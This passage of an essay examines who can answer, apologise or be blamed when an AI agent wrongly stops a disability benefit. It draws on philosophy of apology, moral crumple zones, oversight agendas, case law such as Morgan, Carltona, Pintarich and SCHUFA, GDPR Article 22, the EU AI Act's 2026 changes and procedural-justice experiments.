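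Most of these doubts are about whether officials will really endorse decisions, and they leave open whether genuine endorsement would be enough. To endorse the refusal, an official would have to know the case well enough to form a view and be able to stop the letter if she disagreed. If she would have kept the payments going had she thought the woman unable to work, her reasons are part of why they stopped. But an official who would have signed anything the agent produced has not endorsed the decision. An office could find out whether its officials are really judging the cases by planting errors in some test files and counting how many they catch.

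### Four arrangements

Suppose the refusal was wrong because the agent never retrieved the third medical report. What the woman can get now depends on where in the process the office has put a person.

The agent might only recommend stopping the benefit and leave the decision to an official. The woman can ask the official why she stopped it, and can blame her if she should have noticed the missing report. But an honest answer may include "the agent recommended it". Unless the official had grounds to trust the recommendation, it gave her no reason to think the woman can work.

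The agent might instead make the decision, and an official might review the file before the letter goes out. This differs only slightly from advice, since in both cases the official may see the agent's conclusion before reaching her own. But a reviewer starts with an answer and looks for support for it, so she may have found the reasons she gives only after the decision was made. She can apologise for missing the gap in the records, though she did not create it.

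A third possibility is to let the agent's decision take effect and have an official make a new decision if the woman objects. The serious drawback is that no person considers her case before her money stops. But she gets the best reconsideration of the four arrangements, because the official has her objection and the missing report, and has no earlier view to defend. Even if the official also refuses her, a person has judged her case and can give reasons for the result. Those reasons do not explain the first decision, and the official is not to blame for the weeks without money. This arrangement does nothing for claimants who never object.

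Finally, a manager may answer only for having deployed the agent. If the office tested it badly, the woman can fittingly blame, and perhaps forgive, the manager for that. If the testing was good, the manager can describe it, but there may be nobody to blame.

| Arrangement | Reasons that moved someone | Reconsideration | Someone to blame | An apology | Someone to forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
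| Official decides with the agent's advice | Yes, though the advice may be one of them | Yes, if the official can reopen the case | The official, if she was careless | From the official, for her own decision | The official, if she was at fault |
| Official reviews and endorses the agent's decision | Her reasons for agreeing, if she could have refused | Only if someone looks again after the objection | The official, if her review was careless | From the official, for endorsing the error | The official, if she was at fault |
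| Official decides afresh after an objection | For the new decision only | Yes | Nobody for the first decision, unless managers were careless | From the official, on the office's behalf | The office or its managers, if they were at fault |
| Manager answers only for deploying the agent | Only for using the agent | No, unless she can send the case to an official | The manager, if she was careless | For the deployment, or on the office's behalf | The manager or the office, if at fault |

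Some of the gaps in the table would exist even without the machine. A careful official working alone might also overlook a report that a hospital had misfiled, and she would not be to blame either. Because a machine decided, the woman cannot get an account of why her case first went against her from someone who weighed it. An official who consults the agent's view or reviews its decision can give her a substitute, which is only as good as the official's own examination of the file. An official who decides the case afresh can give her an account from someone who weighed it, but only of that later decision. An office could also combine arrangements, for instance by offering a fresh decision and having a manager answer for the agent.

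### Apology and forgiveness by proxy

People often apologise for things they did not do themselves. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, turned to the families of people who had died in crashes of its aircraft and apologised on the company's behalf. Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, holds that this was an apology by Boeing itself, because the company's norms empowered Calhoun to speak for it. Wringe (2024) agrees that companies and states can apologise for their wrongs and sometimes should.

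Cohen thinks that a company acts only through its members, so its remorse depends in complicated ways on what they feel and do in their various roles. If Calhoun had secretly been delighted by the deaths, that would have defeated the apology. Other people's attitudes might have defeated it too, for example if most shareholders did not care about safety or factory workers were betting on future deaths.

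If this is right, the head of department can give the woman a real apology from the office, even though the agent has no remorse. But if the managers know the agent misses reports and have decided that fixing it would cost too much, the office's apology fails, however sorry the head of department is.

In another of Cohen's examples, someone hires four musicians who do not know one another to play a string quartet for a friend's birthday, and none of them turns up. Each apologises. Cohen sees no further wrong for which "the quartet" should apologise, because there never was a quartet. The engineer, the tester and the manager, however, work for an office that does exist and has duties to claimants, so the office can owe the woman an apology even if none of the three does.

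Anyone who speaks for an institution should make that clear. After the financial crisis of 2008, Andy Hornby, the chief executive of the British bank HBOS, apologised but then said he did not think he was personally culpable. The Philosopher's *The Philosophy of Saying Sorry* (2010) treats this as withdrawing the apology. That seems right if Hornby was apologising for himself. But a head of department could consistently say that she took proper care and that the office still wronged the woman. If she denied that anyone was at fault, it would be harder to see what she was apologising for, although Kiener thinks people can be answerable for harm without fault.

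When a shop assistant is rude, the manager can apologise on behalf of the shop, but the customer may still want to hear from the assistant. A machine decided the woman's case, so there is no equivalent person for her to hear from. The office's apology may be the only one she can get for the decision itself, and she may still feel that something is missing.

According to *Acting on Behalf of Another* (2022), a person who acts on another's behalf needs standing that derives from the other's claims, duties or powers. For example, if a ten-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, he has a duty to make up for it, so his mother can apologise on his behalf. She will probably also make him come along and say sorry. A two-year-old has no such duty, so his mother can apologise only for her own failure to watch him, and pay for the glass.

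As long as machines cannot have duties, the agent is like the two-year-old. Nobody can apologise on its behalf, and a stand-in who appears to do so is speaking for herself or for the office. That need not make her apology worse, since the neighbour does not miss an apology from a toddler. Unlike the toddler's parent, however, the office chose to put something that cannot apologise in charge of other people's incomes, and it may owe the woman a justification for that choice as well.

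Governments apologise for what their predecessors did. Kekewich discusses President Clinton's 1997 apology, on behalf of the United States, to the eight remaining survivors of a study that had monitored men for syphilis while pretending to treat them. Clinton had no part in the study, but he held office in the state that had run it.

Family descent does not seem to give people the same standing. Cohen describes Terrance Lavin, who researched how his great-great-grandfather, a New York policeman, killed Casper Pfost in 1889. Lavin did not apologise, because he thinks it "impertinent" to apologise for an ancestor's actions. Cohen agrees that there is no blood guilt. But the philosopher Daniel Butt points out that the police department still exists and could apologise. By the same reasoning, a new head of department can apologise for a decision the agent made before she arrived, even if the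 office has since replaced the agent.

She also has to say it to the woman. Cohen imagines a wrongdoer who writes deeply contrite entries in a journal, which the victim happens to find. He allows that this may satisfy some people, but others want an exchange, because a wrongdoer who offers an account recognises the victim's power to accept or reject it. The woman might want that too if she obtained an internal report in which the office admitted the error, but nobody there ever spoke to her about it.

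Helmreich observes in *The Apologetic Stance* that an apology can warrant forgiveness even if the wrongdoer has done nothing else to repair the harm, and that failing to apologise gives grounds for continued resentment whatever else he does. If the office does apologise, the woman can forgive the office for treating her case as unimportant, the manager for poor testing, or an official for skimming the file. She cannot forgive any of them for judging her fit to work on incomplete evidence if none of them made that judgment. Nor can anyone else forgive on her behalf. The eight survivors to whom Clinton apologised could accept an apology for what the study did to them, but it is doubtful that they could forgive the government for what it did to the men who had died.

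### Giving the official the machine's reasons

If the official who reviews the agent's decision knew why the agent reached it, she could do more for the woman. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue for this with the example of Herbert, a personnel manager. A hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, because of her race and sex. The system is accredited, so Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased and follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, just as someone who turns on a light may have no way of knowing that this will electrocute her neighbour.

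Herbert is therefore not to blame for the discrimination, and the developers may not be either if they built the least biased system possible. Baum, Mantel and colleagues find this unjust to April, because people made and used the system that harmed her. They think she should be able to demand that someone acknowledge the wrong, apologise and make amends.

If Herbert could see that the system had relied on April's race, he would know what he was doing when he followed it. Even if it had relied on her college and postcode, he might become suspicious. Its reasons would also help him when he disagreed with it. Suppose he had put April among his top three candidates because of her experience and languages, but the system left her out. It might be biased, or it might have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. If he cannot tell which, either choice is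 arbitrary. He needs to know whether he and the system disagree about the facts or about how those facts should count. Telling him that a different fact would have changed the recommendation may not be enough, because he would still have to work out what role that fact played.

The official in the benefits office would learn that the agent had relied on two medical reports, and that a phrase in one of them had made the difference in the classification. She could look for a third report and consider whether the phrase really showed that the woman could work. If she still signed, she would have adopted the agent's reasons as her own, and the woman could question her about them. This seems close to what Susienka asks for. It also provides much of what Tasioulas values, since a person would answer for this decision about this woman.

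A stand-in works only if the explanations of the machine's decision are accurate. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept that many explanations would be approximations, perhaps drawn from a simpler model that imitates the complex one on similar cases. The experiments on models' stated reasoning suggest that an official could easily receive a plausible account that left out something important.

The proposal is also of limited use for giving April someone to blame. If the explanation works, Herbert notices the discrimination and puts her back on the list. She can blame him only if he ignores what he sees or does not bother to look. The main benefit of explaining the system to Herbert is that he is less likely to wrong April, and that is a better reason to do it than giving her someone to blame.

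### Deciding in advance what the agent may do

Herbert approves each decision, but an AI agent acts without that approval. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people do much of their oversight before such an agent starts work. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda", which covers what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

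Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each refusal of a meeting has a good reason, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice. Someone checking the refusals one at a time could easily miss this. The head of the group is answerable for the pattern because supervising students is part of her role. She might justify it, admit that her agenda was inadequate but offer an excuse, or apologise.

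In its agenda, the benefits office might forbid the agent to stop payments while a medical report is missing, and require it to pass conflicting reports to an official. A manager could then tell the woman whether the office had foreseen cases like hers, what it had instructed the agent to do and whether the agent had done it. This answer is much more specific than an explanation of why the office bought the agent, but it is still about a class of cases, like a legislator's defence of a rule. However, the instruction to hand over certain cases means that an official will decide some cases, and the office can choose those where claimants most need a person to weigh the evidence.

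Baum, Kiener and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, because staff can complete the paperwork without changing what the agent does. They think their requirements make this easier to detect but do not prevent it. If people cannot properly inspect an agent's conduct or get it to follow revisions, they think the office should postpone using it. If a well-written agenda fails because of a defect in the system, they hold the provider answerable, so the woman might have to pursue a company she has never dealt with.

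They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say it needs further work before it can cover an institution. This limit matters here because the manager who signs the agenda may have had to accept terms from a ministry, and it is not obvious that she should answer for those terms as if she had chosen them.

### The moral crumple zone

An office that relies on a named person to answer for its agent may be tempted to let her take the blame too. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

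One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

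In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. It crashed into the Atlantic a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. At one point one pilot was pushing his control forward while another pulled back, and the design gave neither any physical sign of what the other was doing. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only much further down that Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type.

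Elish objects that blaming the operators and pilots for their mistakes hides the choices of the designers, managers and regulators who made such mistakes likely. She saw the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that an automatic braking function was off.

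These cases illustrate moral crumple zones but cannot show how common they are. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A wrongly stopped benefit is more like this than like a plane crash, since it usually comes to light slowly and with little publicity. But the letter may carry an official's name, and the woman has no inquiry to establish who was really at fault. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that people employed to supervise automated decisions may end up taking the blame in this way.

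An official who has to review fifty files in a morning has far more time than the pilots had, but she may have little more control over the result than they did. If the office disciplines the official for missing the third report, the woman gets an apology and someone to blame or forgive. But the official would be apologising largely for a workload that her managers set, and the agent would keep missing reports.

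Giving the official the agent's reasons could make this worse. Herbert had an excuse as long as he did not know why the system had rejected April. If the reasons appear on his screen, he may lose that excuse even though he has only two minutes to read them. So an office that gives officials explanations must also give them time to study the explanations and authority to act on them. The woman could ask how long the official spent on the file and whether the official could have refused to sign. If the official spent only two minutes on it and had no real power to refuse, the woman should ask to see the manager.

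## What the law requires of deciders and of those who answer for them

American and British judges had to settle who may decide a case, and who must answer for the result, long before offices had computers, and in the 1930s and 1940s they adopted opposing rules. In the United States, whoever makes certain decisions must consider the evidence personally. In Britain, officials may decide in the name of a minister who has never seen the file, and the minister answers for them.

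### A Secretary who had not read the evidence

Under a 1921 statute, the US Secretary of Agriculture could set the prices that market agents charged for handling livestock, but only after a full hearing. When he set prices for the Kansas City stockyards, the agents complained that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order could not stand if this was true. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The person who made the order had to have considered the evidence, though an examiner could take the testimony and subordinates could sift and analyse it.

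Where this rule applies, an official who signed the woman's letter without considering her file would break it, even if the agent had judged the case perfectly. In a later round of the same dispute, the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he reached his conclusions. The Supreme Court said in 1941 that this should not have happened, because a judge does not have to answer such questions either. So the rule may not support the premise that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it, as it first seems to.

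*Morgan* therefore requires the decider to consider the case, but does not entitle the affected person to question her. Much the same was true of the jury in Taxquet's case, which gave no reasons for its verdict. If an official has left written reasons, American courts normally require strong evidence of bad faith before they will ask what she was thinking, so a claimant who suspects that she signed without reading will rarely be able to prove it.

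### A minister who answers for other people's decisions

During the Second World War, the British government took over a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. A civil servant made the decision, and the responsible minister had not considered the matter. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that this was lawful. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally, so the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision, and would also have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently.

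The minister is the closest equivalent to a stand-in in the older law, and the arrangement suggests that a stand-in can be respectable. Unlike at the benefits office, an official under the minister had actually weighed the case. The minister also answered to Parliament, though that is little help to a company that wants to know why it has lost its factory.

The principle also has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order for his detention. The judges relied on the wording of the legislation and on the seriousness of locking someone up without trial.

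Lord Greene was talking about officials, and it is doubtful that his reasoning extends to a machine. Parliament has removed that doubt for British benefits. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions that belong to the minister, as long as an official is responsible for the computer's operation. That official need not have looked at any claim, so the Act requires only the weakest kind of stand-in.

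### A letter that was not a decision

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a Mr Pintarich asking for a single payment of about A$839,000, which the letter said included interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest. An official had typed some details into a program that generated a standard letter, and had not read the letter before it went out.

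In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had never decided to waive Pintarich's interest, because its letter to him expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. They said a decision ordinarily requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that the legal idea of a decision must change as machines take over the work, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it has told someone it decided.

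The majority's view of decisions resembles Tasioulas's view of judging, since both require a mind to settle the matter, but Pintarich lost because of it. If a court took the same approach to the woman's letter, she could still argue that the office had no lawful basis for stopping her money, but she might have trouble demanding reasons for a decision that nobody made. She is better off if the law treats the agent's output as the office's decision, and the law may have to adopt that fiction to make an office answerable. Australia's social security legislation treats decisions by computer this way.

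### Europe's rule against decisions by machine alone

A 1978 French law barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

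The benefits office would rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, so the woman's safeguards would depend largely on that law's terms. Under a recital to the GDPR, which guides interpretation but is not binding on its own, those safeguards should include human intervention and an explanation. Because the agent uses her medical records, the office would also need either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

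Article 22 requires a human to make the decision unless an exception applies, but it does not require the human decider to give reasons. Under an exception, the person affected gets only a review, and the article does not explicitly require the reviewer to start afresh, find out why the machine decided as it did, or reply to what the affected person says.

An office might try to avoid the rule by having an official click "approve". Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an official's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts.

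### Who decided, and what they must explain

The EU's Court of Justice had to determine who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it described its method only in general terms and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the actual decisions.

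In the *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

In *Pintarich*, the Australian judges held that a letter announcing a decision did not record one, because nobody had reached a conclusion. The European judges treated a number as a decision even though the company that produced it had refused nobody anything. They asked which party could give the person what the law promised her, and placed the duty on that party. Their ruling does not mean that a human judged her case, but it makes it harder for the two companies to send her back and forth.

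If the supervisor who approves fifty outcomes in a morning draws strongly on the agent's recommendations, a court could rely on *SCHUFA* to treat each recommendation as the decision. This is uncertain because *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, whereas the agent and the supervisor belong to one office.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) dealt with what a credit-scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. It might help to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company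 claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

So the Court requires an explanation of what caused the decision, because a person needs it to express her view and contest the decision. A justification composed afterwards would not satisfy the Court, even if it were sound. If the benefits office passed on the agent's own account of its reasons without checking that it was accurate, it might well fall short of this standard. But the company can meet the whole duty by letter, without the customer ever speaking to anyone.

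### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those listed in Annex III include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, which would cover the woman's agent.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The purpose of this oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer supervises the machine and may or may not also review individual cases, so she could do all this well without ever learning the woman's name. Article 14 does not entitle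 the woman to talk to the overseer.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives an "affected person" the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

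This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision with the machine's help. It does not depend on a mistake, so it covers correct refusals, where a duty is hard to establish if answerability is based on harm. The article that creates the right entitles the person to an explanation from an institution. It attributes the decision to the organisation, much as *Carltona* attributes an official's decision to the minister, and does not require any particular person to give the explanation.

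### What has changed in 2026

The EU has postponed part of this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that govern access to essential services, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In the regulation's recitals, the EU blames the delay on the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act.

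Article 14 is among the postponed rules. Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe says the amendments do not change the dates of obligations they do not specifically address. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is also postponed, so an office could argue that there are not yet any high-risk systems for the right to cover. The duty to tell people that such a system has been used on them is postponed too, and a claimant who doesn't know about the agent is unlikely to ask about its role.

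A separate data bill, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could change Article 22 of the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the bill would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, who negotiate through the Council, seem to have resisted this. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and treats it as a right of the individual.

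The compromise does make the exception for contracts easier to use. A June draft of the Council of the EU's negotiating position would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, an applicant rejected by a lender's system can argue that automation was not necessary because the lender could have employed a person. The change would remove that argument. It would not directly affect the woman, whose benefit does not depend on a contract.

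The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the two sides will negotiate only after that (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The existing Article 22 is therefore still the law in December 2026.

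### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 drops Article 22's general prohibition. Under the Act's rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions about a person by machine if they tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely survive for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so they would still protect the woman.

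The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers make regulations about what that means. This is more explicit than Article 22. For most decisions, though, the Act gives people a review and some information but no right to have a human decide in the first place.

A British benefit claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal, usually after asking the benefits office to reconsider. The tribunal can hear her in person and decide the case again, and she can ask for written reasons. She can therefore get a decider who listens to her and explains the result, but only if she persists to the end of the process.

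The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy regulator completed rules for businesses in 2025, and those already using automated systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care, where technology wholly or substantially replaces human judgment. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

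Consumers can generally opt out of such systems, which would leave a person to decide. But a business need not offer an opt-out if it chooses instead to let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

California's rules do not bind benefits agencies. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, to people affected by "high-impact" AI. This provides only for review, and agencies can waive the requirement in some circumstances.

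### Whether anyone should have a right to a human decision

The American law professor Aziz Huq thinks legislators were wrong to offer people a human decision at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for such a right: humans might be more accurate across the population; people might have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons; machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned or tailored to the individual; and automation might harm people other than the subject of the decision. Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right, and that the better remedy is usually a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people can enforce in court.

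His proposal would do a lot for claimants whom a bad system has wrongly refused. Where a machine makes fewer mistakes than officials, as in the example of the 10,000 claims, a right to a human decision could leave people worse off. A right to a good machine would protect the lower error rate and would also expose the agent that misreads dates.

A well-calibrated refusal can still come without an explanation. Huq's argument is stronger against the claim that a human must make the decision than against the claim that a human must answer for it, because an office can improve its machine and also employ someone to talk to the people it refuses. If the people who want human deciders mainly want someone to answer for the decision, Huq could accept that without abandoning his position.

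### What the human is there to do

*A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, 2025) criticizes EU law for repeatedly adding people to automated systems without a shared account of what they should achieve. The AI Act provides for human oversight, the GDPR for human intervention, and the EU's rules for online platforms for human review. Schwemer and Koivisto say that Article 14 of the AI Act assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities, and they ask whether a person's mere presence is supposed to create accountability. They suspect that lawmakers trust humans partly because human failings are familiar.

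The criticism seems fair. If an official is there to catch errors, the office should measure how many she catches, and replace her with a better check if one exists. If she is there to answer to the woman, the official's error rate matters less than whether she knows the file, has time to talk and can change the outcome. An official chosen for one of these jobs may be useless at the other. Schwemer and Koivisto suggest defining the various roles together so that narrower laws can use the definitions, though they accept that this would not settle why humans should be involved.

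Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) that it is no longer enough for the law to demand reasons, because chatbots can now imitate legal reasoning. He thinks that in many cases a human should have to work out the reasons in response to what the person affected has argued. He makes exceptions for simple cases with low stakes, such as a fine for running a red light caught on camera.

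His main example is a plan in Nevada to have a Google system draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. Officials expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check each draft and sign it if she agreed. If she signed too readily, the claimant might be stuck with the result, because a court hearing a further appeal generally cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own.

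Pasquale disagrees with those who would say that a machine drafting an opinion for a judge is only doing what a clerk does. He argues that a clerk understands something of the life the ruling will affect, while a language model predicts words. His argument depends on disputed claims about what machines can understand, and it would not persuade someone who cares only whether the draft is right.

His legal argument is stronger. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge to Hindmarsh Island, a minister had to consider people's representations before deciding whether to protect land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. Some of the women's reasons were confidential, and the minister relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had told him. Staff could help him learn what the documents said, but he could not simply adopt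 their assessment of the arguments' merits. If relying on a human's summary does not satisfy that duty, relying on a machine's presumably doesn't either, however good the summary is.

*Tickner* depended on a statute that required the minister himself to consider the material, so it does not show that every official has this duty. Pasquale mentions a later case with more than 700 pages of submissions and accepts that a minister need not read them all, as long as he considers the core arguments. If there are too many cases even for that, Pasquale thinks more people should be given the power to decide.

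Enforcing such a duty is hard. American courts already refuse to uphold an agency's decision for reasons that its lawyers thought of later, but that rule does not require a person to have written the original reasons. Pasquale considers "thoughtfulness audits", an idea from the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who doubts that anyone can easily define or verify rubber-stamping. A signed ruling may not show whether the referee spent an hour or a minute on the case.

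### Accuracy and respect as reasons for a rule

Even when the law gives someone a hearing before a human, the hearing's purpose may only be to get the facts right. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before ending a poor family's welfare payments, and that the decider should state her reasons and the evidence she relied on. This comes closer than any of the European rules to making the decider answerable.

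Six years later, in *Mathews v Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend this to disability benefits. An agency had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a wrong decision and the chance that more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It held that the hearing could come after the payments ended, partly because written medical evidence was usually reliable. Under this test, as the woman's agent becomes more accurate, her claim to an earlier hearing weakens. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court at the time for leaving out the dignity of the people affected.

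The UK Supreme Court took a different view in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners whom the board had refused an oral hearing. Lord Reed accepted that hearings lead to better decisions, but said that they also show due respect to people whose rights are at stake, who should be able to take part if they have something relevant to say. The board therefore could not refuse a hearing just because the prisoner was unlikely to succeed. *Osborn* is good evidence that respect has influenced at least some judges, but it does not show that they were right. Because the board makes its own decisions, the case also tells us little about whether a stand-in would have been enough.

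The European rules are unclear about their purpose. When the Commission was drafting the 1995 rule, it worried that officials would defer to a computer's apparent objectivity and give up their own responsibility. The GDPR's recital on automated decisions also aims to correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. Either concern could justify letting the woman ask for a human. But once human reviewers start making the results worse, legislators will have a reason to repeal a right meant to prevent errors, though not one meant to show her respect.

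## What experiments and surveys show about affected people

Psychologists have long debated whether preventing errors or showing respect matters more to the people who get a hearing. Their field, procedural justice, studies how fair people find the way a decision was made, whether or not they like the result.

In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome. On this account, the woman values a hearing because she can point out the missing medical report. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later proposed that people also learn where they stand with an authority from how it treats them. An official who listens to the woman shows that her view counts, and she may value that even if the decision stays the same.

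In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate the two motives. They gave students a task with a performance target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only once the target could no longer change, and the rest had no say. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, so influence mattered to them. But those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

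This supports the idea that a hearing can express respect. It also suggests that a benefits office could easily seem fair by letting claimants talk to someone who has no power to change anything.

*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's wish to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority that would receive their complaint. So we can't assume that findings about human authorities carry over to machines. In a review of workplace research, Cropanzano and co-authors (2001) add a third motive for caring about fair treatment, which is that people think it is morally right.

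Outcomes also seem to matter more to how satisfied people are with a result, while procedures matter more to what they think of the institution, according to Brockner and Wiesenfeld's (1996) review of earlier studies. This fits the woman who gets her arrears and still thinks badly of the office.

### Job seekers choose between hiring systems

If people value an appeal because it corrects errors, they should value it more when errors are common, whereas the error rate should matter less if they value it as a sign of respect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two accounts on 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three quarters of whom said an AI system had evaluated them before.

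Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers varied six features of the systems randomly and independently so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. This design is called a conjoint experiment.

One feature was whether the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. Another was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). The other four were present or absent: a meaningful explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

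The table gives the average effect of each change on the chance that a participant chose the system. An effect of 0.100 means ten percentage points.

| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
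| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 |

Participants chose systems 32 per cent of the time when the AI decided alone and about 60 per cent of the time when a human decided after AI suggestions. Having a human decide mattered about as much to them as preventing the wrongful rejection of two in every ten qualified applicants. The audit had the smallest effect, perhaps because a rejected applicant can't use it to get her application reviewed again.

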